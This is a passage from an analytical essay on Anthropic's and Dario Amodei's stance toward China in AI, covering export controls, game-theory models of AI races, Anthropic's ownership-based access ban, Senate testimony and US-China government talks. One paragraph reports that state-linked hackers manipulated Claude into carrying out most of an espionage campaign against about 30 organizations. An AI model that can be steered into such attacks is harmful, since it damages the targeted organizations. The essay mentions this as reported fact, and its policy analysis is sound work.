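This is a much larger demand than the United States made of the Soviet Union in any arms control treaty. Those treaties limited particular weapons and left the two governments free to compete in every other way. Amodei's essay also says democracies could use their advantage to win "the information war" against autocracies, offer AI services that those governments cannot block, and give every dissident an AI as skilled at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Many readers would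 welcome this, but China's leaders, who remember the collapse of Soviet Communist rule in 1991, would be bargaining with a coalition that hoped to weaken their own hold on power.

The essay leaves open how long the lead needs to last. Amodei writes that even a temporary advantage might be enough, and then that democracies might turn it into a durable one. A temporary lead is compatible with a later agreement between equals, but Goldstein and Salib think China would never agree to a permanent lead.

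### Two articles in January 2025

On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The article urged the new administration to combine strong export controls with a push to develop AI at home. It predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields, and said Trump could secure a "historic advantage" for America and other free countries.

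Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and appeared to have cost far less. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He argued that developers were finding cheaper ways to train models every year but spent the savings on training better ones, so whoever had the most chips would still lead.

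Amodei described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. In one, China could get millions of advanced chips, and both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI. He did not expect this balance to last, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. In the other, China could not get the chips, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, he thought they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a footnote, he wrote that the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

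This argument for a lead is based on the balance of power and has almost nothing to do with loss of control. A reader who knew Amodei only from these two articles could easily have missed his worry about racing.

### "The two things aren't really opposed"

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls when the AI safety community, Amodei included, had warned for years about racing. "The two things aren't really opposed," Amodei said, adding that he was still concerned about a race. He worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, AI's value to each would make it rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and nothing would stop them.

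Opponents of AI safety legislation had argued that if the United States slowed down, China would jump ahead. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He thought the United States therefore had to pursue two conflicting goals, staying ahead of China and protecting itself from the AI it was building. He wanted it to stay ahead because he did not trust an authoritarian government with powerful AI and because he thought a close contest would produce a race.

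He went on to say that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls partly avoid this problem because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to hurry. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. Americans might then spend six months of that lead making their systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate everyone else, and would have no good options.

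Amodei said that the plan might be futile, and that safety and a lead involved real trade-offs and were hard to achieve together. He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible. In the long run, he said, the world would need some kind of international governance of AI, which would go better if the United States negotiated "from a place of strength". He thought a lead would let America be more generous. He said the plan could not be simply to crush America's adversaries, and he doubted that would work anyway.

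In the meantime, American companies could rent their models to Chinese users over the internet for work on new drugs or cleaner energy, while refusing requests about building hydrogen bombs or tracking submarines. This offer is more specific and more generous than the one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, since Chinese users could have access before their government gave up anything.

### What a six-month delay costs

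Suppose American developers stop improving their models for six months to work on safety, while Chinese developers carry on as before. If the Americans begin with a 12-month lead, they end with a six-month lead. If they begin three months ahead, China catches up halfway through and ends three months ahead. A government that cares about the lead would call off the delay before then, and might never allow it to start. If Washington insisted on keeping a lead of at least three months, a 12-month lead would allow nine months of delay and a three-month lead would allow none.

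The example assumes that China's pace stays the same. If a shortage of chips slowed Chinese developers by a third, they would make only four months' progress during the delay, and the 12-month lead would shrink to eight months instead of six. But if the Chinese government responded to the restrictions with enough money and effort to speed its developers up by half, they would make nine months' progress, and the lead would shrink to three. The case for using export controls to buy time therefore requires that the controls slow China down more than they spur it on.

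A six-month delay for one model also leaves developers with six fewer months of lead for the next, unless the lead grows again. The lead was short at the time of the interview. Amodei had estimated in January that DeepSeek's model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. A six-month delay would have left the United States one to four months ahead.

The lead would also disappear if China stole the models. Amodei admitted that protecting the models from theft by a determined government for two years would be "quite challenging". He described Anthropic's security at the time as strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. Anthropic's scaling policy reserved protection against theft by governments for later, more dangerous models.

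### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that can test Amodei's reasoning. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

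A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That is also the second team's chance of success, and so its expected payoff from overtaking. If it holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It will therefore hold back as long as

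s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to avoid a disaster too, so it takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge. In equilibrium its safety is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. A few invented values show how this works:

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
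| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

The top rows support Amodei and give a mathematical form of the claim he made to Schneider. In these rows, rivals with equal capabilities take no precautions, and each increase in the gap lets the leader be more careful.

The last row supports his critics, because halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the gap. A policy that doubled both would not reduce the risk. Armstrong and his coauthors recommend building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. In his essays, Amodei also assumes a good deal of enmity from the start. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", which suggests a value of e close to 1, and a higher e requires a larger lead.

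The gap in the model is also between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. An American leader's closest competitor was therefore probably another American company, and restricting chip sales to China does not widen the gap between those two. A lead over China improves safety only if American companies act as a single team, which would take a law or an agreement among them. In most versions of the model, adding teams also raises the risk of disaster. If capabilities vary between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

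The model also assumes that a narrow win is as good as a wide one, so the leader spends its whole surplus on safety. That assumption is more favorable to Amodei's case than his own writing is. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* also gives the United States a reason to keep its lead, which might become permanent, and the entente strategy calls for robust military superiority. A government that wanted a permanent lead and military superiority would be reluctant to spend six months of its lead on safety.

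Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In the two-team example above, the risk falls from 83% to 75%. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Without any information about capabilities, it worries more about the disaster it might cause if it wins. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy would also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

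Later work has weakened the case for secrecy. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, although states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. Shared knowledge is not safer when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and Amodei's belief that a temporary lead could become lasting suggests that AI may be such a case. The paper also cites earlier research in which a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. American companies that exaggerated China's progress could do harm in this way even if no one in China paid attention to their claims.

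### Laggards that take risks

In the 2013 model the second team never causes the disaster, because the leader always wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the state that is behind can gamble. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely.

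Whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one then depends on the level of enmity and how capable the weaker state is. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state is so far behind that cutting corners on safety would probably fail, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no better way to win, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. More enmity never makes the race safer under any conditions they examine.

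Amodei can argue that a rival too far behind will not gamble. His target of a two-year lead might put China in that position, especially if it could not get the chips to catch up. But in early 2025 China was a few months behind and had, by his own description, very talented engineers, and neither government trusted the other. That looks more like the dangerous case. A lead large enough to frustrate a rival but too small to discourage it could be worse than no lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same danger, as its title indicates.

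Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version of the technology when the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. When the chance is a little higher, the weaker state prefers to wait, and above about 20% the leader also holds back its most powerful version. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore lead both states to use their most powerful versions, though further improvements reduce the risk. For Amodei's plan, this means six months of safety work might not help much if it only made developers confident enough to go faster.

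None of these results shows how a leader could get its rival to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and, in return, the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. This resembles the carrot in the entente strategy. Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

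In the model, such a bargain can work where paying the laggard would fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. For the same reason, when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain is possible only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

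Amodei's offer to rent models to Chinese users is closer to the payments that fail. An American company could cut off access whenever it liked, and its Chinese customers would not have learned how to build the models themselves. China would have to trust the United States to go on sharing after it no longer needed to. Amodei's answer is that a strong America could safely be generous, but this is a prediction about American politics, and China would have no way to hold the United States to it. The gap in the theoretical model is also in knowledge rather than chips, so the result casts doubt on Anthropic's 2026 argument that a bigger lead always makes agreement easier, but does not disprove it.

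Beliefs about the rival may matter as much as the size of the gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. When the danger is in a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. The 2026 experiment is based on a game with the same structure. If two players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, only the unsafe outcome is stable when the maximum risk of losing everything is below about 52%, only the safe outcome is stable when it is above about 92%, and both are stable in between. In games like these, a prominent developer might help cause a race by saying that the two countries will race "by default", as Amodei told ChinaTalk.

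### The first objections

Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* the same month Amodei published it. He wrote that "scaling quickly" was another way of saying "racing to build AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that if the West pursued this strategy, China was virtually certain to do the same, and both would then cut corners on safety. He called the result a "suicide race" because if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it, whereas an ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser.

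Tegmark proposed instead to develop AI "tools" that people can control. More general systems would stay off the market until their makers could show that they were safe, as drug companies must do with new medicines. For the most dangerous systems, the rules would also cover development. The United States and China would each adopt such standards for their own protection, without needing to trust each other. Later they could harmonize the standards and press other countries to follow.

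Tegmark probably overstates how much China's choices depend on Western strategy, since Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI years before Amodei's essay. His stronger argument is that the problem of control is so far from solved that a lead of six months, or even two years, would make little difference. Amodei's example and the 2013 model both assume that a developer with a few spare months can use them to make its AI safer, but if Tegmark is right, a lead only determines which country loses control first.

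A commenter on Tegmark's essay argued that people also disagree because they fear different outcomes. Those who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control will tend to find the entente strategy reasonable, while those with the opposite fear will tend to find it reckless. Another commenter had not expected "the good guys" at Anthropic to be "pouring gasoline" on a race. Elsewhere on AI safety researchers' forums, critics asked whether Anthropic was partly responsible for speeding up the international race, and why it had not done more to seek out Chinese developers and propose cooperation.

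In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that any cooperation would probably come through contacts between researchers, that he had nothing against Chinese engineers, and that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He urged DeepSeek to take the dangers seriously, because its model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models withhold information about biological weapons. But he described no attempt by Anthropic to talk to DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. He mentioned only American government delegations, which he had heard met with little interest from the Chinese side. His first hope for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come and work in the United States, which would have helped American companies but not cooperation between the two countries.

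The critics also asked what would happen if American companies raced ahead and then found that they could not safely continue. They would then need China's cooperation after years of trying to hold it back, and that cooperation might be harder to get than at the start. Amodei did not expect much from talks until there was stronger evidence of danger, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing that evidence should be their "number one task". But SALT I alone took longer to negotiate than the largest lead he considered possible, so governments that waited for conclusive evidence before starting serious talks could use up the entire lead before they had a deal.

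## Access bans, testimony and harsher language, September 2025 to January 2026

In early 2025 Amodei suggested that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on new drugs or cleaner energy. But in September, Anthropic extended its ban on customers inside China to Chinese-controlled companies everywhere else. Three months later one of its executives submitted a written statement to the Senate that asked for tighter restrictions on China and did not mention talks with China. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling chips to China with arming North Korea, and then published an essay explaining why he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI.

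### The ownership rule

Anthropic's terms of service barred customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but companies from those countries could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic tried to close this route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a restricted country, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. If a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore software firm, for example, the Singapore firm cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are Singaporean.

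Anthropic said that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the people running them would prefer not to. It said a subsidiary might also use Claude to build products for the Chinese military or to train a competing model by distillation. Anthropic was also concerned that such companies could use Claude to compete with American and allied technology firms.

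An executive put Anthropic's lost revenue from the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, said no major American AI company had formally and publicly imposed such a ban before. He expected a modest commercial effect at first, because Chinese companies were already choosing local models. Anthropic could afford the loss, having just raised $13 billion. Still, its willingness to give up sales is evidence that it believes at least some of what it says about China.

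The rule was hard to enforce. By mid-2026 the Financial Times had found Chinese companies still using Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ant Financial gave employees accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they accessed using software that hides a user's location. This reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by looking for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer.

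The rule matters for cooperation because it applies to customers based on who owns them, regardless of what they want to do. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore that wanted help designing a cancer drug would be excluded, even though Amodei had offered to support this kind of work. Anthropic could reopen access as part of a deal, but its announcement included no conditions for doing so.

### What Anthropic asked the Senate for

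On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), made four requests:

- strict controls on AI chips, with no sales to China of Nvidia's H200 or anything similar
- tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, including parts and servicing, which allies would match
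- limits on remote access, both to chips in foreign data centers and to American frontier models
- voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which the United States would develop with allies and partners

The limits on model access would apply a rule similar to Anthropic's ownership rule to its competitors. This would make the rule more effective, since a Chinese company that loses Claude can otherwise switch to another American model. It would also mean that Anthropic is not the only company to lose the business.

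Chhabra said access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them. Together, those figures imply roughly 400 times as much computing power. Five months later, Anthropic cited an estimate that put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's, which implies a ratio of 25. The figures cover different years and companies. Both show a large American advantage, but they differ too much for either to be a good basis for predicting how long it will last.

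Chhabra proposed no cooperation with China in his statement. He told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not want "complementarity or coexistence" with the United States. He described the deal he thought it wanted as a trap, in which America would supply its best technology in return for permission to buy minerals and magnets, but only until China could make the technology itself. Someone who believes this will also expect China to break a safety agreement as soon as that becomes useful.

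Chhabra's allied standards would cover misaligned behavior, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. In March 2025 Amodei had named this as the one danger where he could imagine narrow cooperation with China. Chhabra instead expected common standards to make allied countries prefer American models, noting that leading Chinese developers do not usually publish their tests for such behavior.

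Leaving talks out of one statement does not prove that Anthropic had stopped supporting them. A request for talks would have been appropriate, because the committee oversees American diplomacy, but the hearing was about countering China. The company also had a new reason for distrust, because in September it had detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organizations and doing 80 to 90% of the work.

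Chhabra stressed that the contest was between systems of government, not between peoples. He also told the senators that "the race is ours to lose", but in its May 2026 paper Anthropic objected to the word "race".

### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

Within weeks of the testimony, President Trump approved H200 sales to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, that the decision was "crazy" and a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

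Amodei explained the comparison in a discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked about the administration's argument that chip sales would tie China to American suppliers. Amodei compared this to the United States selling North Korea nuclear weapons and declaring victory because Boeing had made the casings. He was ridiculing the idea that a sale helps America whenever an American company profits from it. Semafor (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, which he was criticizing, was a major investor in Anthropic.

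The comparison makes that point well but exaggerates the danger of a chip. An H200 can help design a missile or read medical scans, while a nuclear weapon has no civilian use. Centrifuges would be a better comparison, because they can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Governments restrict their sale and also negotiate with countries that have them. Comparing chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea leaves no room for negotiation, because no number of weapons would be acceptable.

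Amodei and Hassabis also discussed slowing AI development. Amodei expected AI to surpass humans at almost everything within a few years, perhaps within one or two, while Hassabis thought it would take five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the longer period. When Minton Beddoes suggested that he could slow down, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, a description that leaves out OpenAI and every other American developer. He was "very confident that we can work out" that contest.

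Hassabis wanted international cooperation on matters such as minimum safety standards for releasing AI systems. China would have to concede less to agree to such standards than to agree to a slowdown, because a developer can meet a safety standard and keep improving its models. Amodei did not take up the idea on stage.

### What *The Adolescence of Technology* says about cooperation

Six days later, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his longest statement on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that powerful AI is simple enough to build that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies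 held back, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is too valuable to them economically and militarily and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

Governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons even though those weapons were extremely valuable to them, so the value of AI does not by itself rule out an agreement. Enforcement is a harder problem, but Amodei does not discuss how governments might check compliance, even though he considers chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. If he is right, inspectors could start by counting chips. He also demands more evidence for other people's pessimism than for his own. He dismisses confident predictions that AI will seek power as theoretical arguments with too little evidence, but he offers no evidence from actual negotiations that China would refuse a serious offer.

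Instead of an agreement, he proposes a "slight moderation" in the pace of development. He had described the same plan to ChinaTalk, with chip controls buying time for safety work. He adds that laws and industry standards would restrain competition among companies in the democracies.

Amodei's plan does not need China's consent, but he says in a footnote that it cannot work for more than a few years, because authoritarian countries will eventually build their own chips. He does not explain in the essay how democracies would go on developing AI carefully after that.

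#### An exception for biological weapons

Amodei is "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, but he makes one exception, for biological weapons. He fears that AI could soon guide someone with no training in biology through making one. He thinks countries might achieve some restraint here because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks", and he cites the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent.

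The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, but its weapons program served the state. China's government would gain nothing from a chatbot that helped terrorists make a virus, so it would have much less reason to cheat. Compliance might also be easier to check, because foreign experts can download an open-weight model and test whether it gives dangerous help. Models that a company keeps to itself would be harder to check. An agreement of this kind would place the greatest burden on developers that release open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because users can remove the safeguards.

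The exception had changed since March 2025, when Amodei singled out loss of control. In the essay, he proposes to address that risk through better training, research into how models work, monitoring and public disclosure, and domestic legislation. He does not suggest discussing the risk with China. An AI that escaped its developers' control could threaten the Chinese government as much as an engineered virus could, so his reasoning about bioterrorism seems to apply to loss of control too.

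#### The Party and the people

In the essay, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups most likely to use AI to seize power, ahead of democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He says he has no animus against China, and that it is simply the country that most combines advanced AI with autocracy and high-tech surveillance. He says he admires the Chinese people, who he thinks would suffer most from AI-enabled repression and who have no voice in what their government does.

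Anthropic's policies cannot follow this distinction very closely. A chip embargo affects Chinese hospitals and universities as well as the army, and the ownership rule excludes companies regardless of what their owners think of the Party. Chhabra acknowledged part of this when he said he regretted that Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers cannot use the best AI, though he blamed their government.

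The distinction also does little to make an agreement easier, because the government would have to sign it. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He calls for an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and thinks some uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. He also describes, but does not fully endorse, the view that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Whatever the moral case for these positions, they would worry Chinese negotiators for the same reason as the entente strategy.

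### Can talk of a race start one?

Critics argue that such language is self-fulfilling, because treating a rival as an enemy in a race gives that rival a reason to race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University had already warned that talk of a race can breed insecurity and discourage cooperation even if nobody is racing yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence.

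Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* applies this criticism to Amodei's essay. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as he says, great-power competition is suicidal. It compares his "entente" of democracies to the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War, and complains that he never considers the security dilemma. It also says he asks the wrong question about China, because autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, while foreigners should worry about whether it attacks other countries. The magazine considers the United States much worse in that respect.

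The distinction between autocratic and aggressive governments is useful but addresses only part of Amodei's case. He objects to AI-enabled repression even if it stays inside China, and he worries about what any government might do with overwhelming military superiority, whatever its record. The magazine also unfairly describes his view as good democracies against bad autocracies. He ranks democracies as the second most serious threat and wants firm limits on their use of AI for surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. The magazine's point about the security dilemma is stronger, because Amodei never discusses in the essay how Beijing would react to a coalition that set out to contain it.

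The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. This criticism of Amodei's language is easier for Anthropic to act on than criticism of his policy, since the company could drop the comparisons with North Korea and still ask for the same controls.

#### The steps in the argument

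For Anthropic's language to help cause a race, several things must happen. Chinese leaders must notice it and take it as a sign of American intentions. They must then push AI development harder, or resist talks more, than they would have in response to the chip controls alone. American officials must see this reaction as proof of hostility and respond in kind. The added pressure must then lead developers to do less safety work.

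China's commerce ministry cited one of Amodei's later essays as proof of American ambitions, which is some evidence that Chinese officials are listening. Anthropic also provides a good example of Americans treating Chinese ambition as a reason to compete harder. Chhabra quoted an April 2025 speech in which President Xi Jinping urged the Party to "face up to the gap" in AI and seize the initiative. Chhabra told the senators that this admission of weakness should sharpen their focus, then asked for tighter controls. A Chinese official could likewise quote Chhabra's testimony in Beijing to argue for competing harder.

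The evidence is weakest on whether the language changes what China does. In his speech, Xi treated the gap as a reason to mobilize, but he spoke after years of American chip controls and before any of the events in this section. Nothing in the speech suggests that an American company's choice of words made a difference. The evidence is also weak on whether the language affects Chinese safety work. Chinese developers may publish little about their safety tests because they are in a hurry, because they have less experience with such testing, or because they face less pressure to disclose it.

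Even a small effect on China's pace could matter if it lasted. If hostile language made Chinese developers work 10% faster, the US lead would shrink by about 18 days during a six-month American delay. Over three years it would shrink by more than three and a half months, a large part of a 12-month lead. The 10% figure is invented, and the true effect could be zero.

#### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic's defenders can reply that China did not need encouragement. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Chhabra, China had been investing heavily in chips for more than a decade. Amodei writes in a footnote that selling China chips will not make it dependent on American suppliers, because it is determined to build its own industry "one way or another".

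This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic started the race. But the company's language could still have an effect, because a government that already wants to lead can decide to spend more or take greater risks. A country could also pursue a leading AI industry for decades without rushing to build systems that surpass humans.

Another defense is that Anthropic has to persuade people in Washington, where fear of China gets more attention than fear of runaway AI. Chhabra's testimony fits this defense. He praised the first Trump administration's technology policies, criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly, and presented export controls as a way to preserve American dominance. A company that talked only about shared dangers might have had less influence over chip policy.

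The approach has had mixed results at best so far. Chhabra welcomed the administration's decision not to sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips, and Anthropic's lobbying may have helped with that. He also asked it not to sell the H200, but Trump approved those sales within weeks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals. If harsh language leads to few restrictions, the harm it might do to later negotiations is harder to justify.

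That drawback matters more because Amodei estimates that chip controls can hold China back for only a few years. After that, the United States could slow down without giving up its lead only if China agreed, and Chinese officials would judge any proposed agreement partly by what Americans had said about them in the meantime.

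## Government talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to August 2026

By May 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. They had also signed a declaration with other countries and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. This is a short record for judging whether China would cooperate with a country that restricts its supply of chips.

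The talks began in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries (The Diplomat, *Striking a Balance*, 2024). Later that month, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

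### The Geneva talks

The experts met on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a senior official at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side.

Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, said China had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that a leading role for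 the UN could sideline the United States. Both governments called the talks constructive, but neither announced an agreement or a date for another meeting.

The usual explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's account mentions.

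Judging by the official list of participants, this explanation seems too simple. China's delegation included officials from its science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator, as well as diplomats. The two Americans in charge were security and diplomatic officials. The list does not name everyone in the room, so the Chinese side may still have lacked experts, but that complaint comes mainly from Americans. There is stronger evidence that the two sides wanted different things, because both governments' accounts show it. China would probably have brought up export controls even if it had sent a delegation of engineers.

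### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China also had to differ publicly with Russia.

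MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each wanted to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and the negotiators only had to settle when and how to say so. The statement shows that China will agree with the United States about an AI danger while under American chip controls, but also that such agreement can be slow, even on a sentence that required little of either country.

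The same month, the United States launched an international network of government AI safety institutes and did not invite China. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration in effect suspended the AI talks, as RSIS (2024), a Singapore think tank, had warned after Geneva that it might. For most of the next year the two governments argued about chips instead, and in autumn 2025 China announced severe export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. A few Americans kept pressing for something more ambitious. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) told Trump that an "AI deal" with China could define his legacy.

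### Trading chips for safety

If Chinese diplomats want chips and American officials want safety, the two sides could make a deal. The United States would relax its export controls on AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures, such as testing whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Singer says Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 and should do so again. Thorbecke (2026) likewise argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that governments should not trade chip access for promises about cross-border dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose offering China chips in return for limits on its open-weight models, and they would not use safety talks to press for those limits, because China would see this as an attempt to make its companies less competitive.

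The United States has good reason to be wary of the trade. If China would test its models anyway to protect itself, the United States would gain nothing. Otherwise, it would get a promise that is hard to check, and the chips would stay in Chinese data centers even if China broke that promise. Chinese developers could meanwhile use the chips to build more powerful models, which would make the promised precautions more important.

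This reasoning is less convincing for a slowdown. A country has its own reasons to test a model for dangerous abilities, but slowing down reduces its companies' sales and its government's influence. China would want something in return, and in Geneva it asked for relief from export controls. Amodei wants China to slow down eventually, but he also wants to keep the controls, which rules out the most obvious concession.

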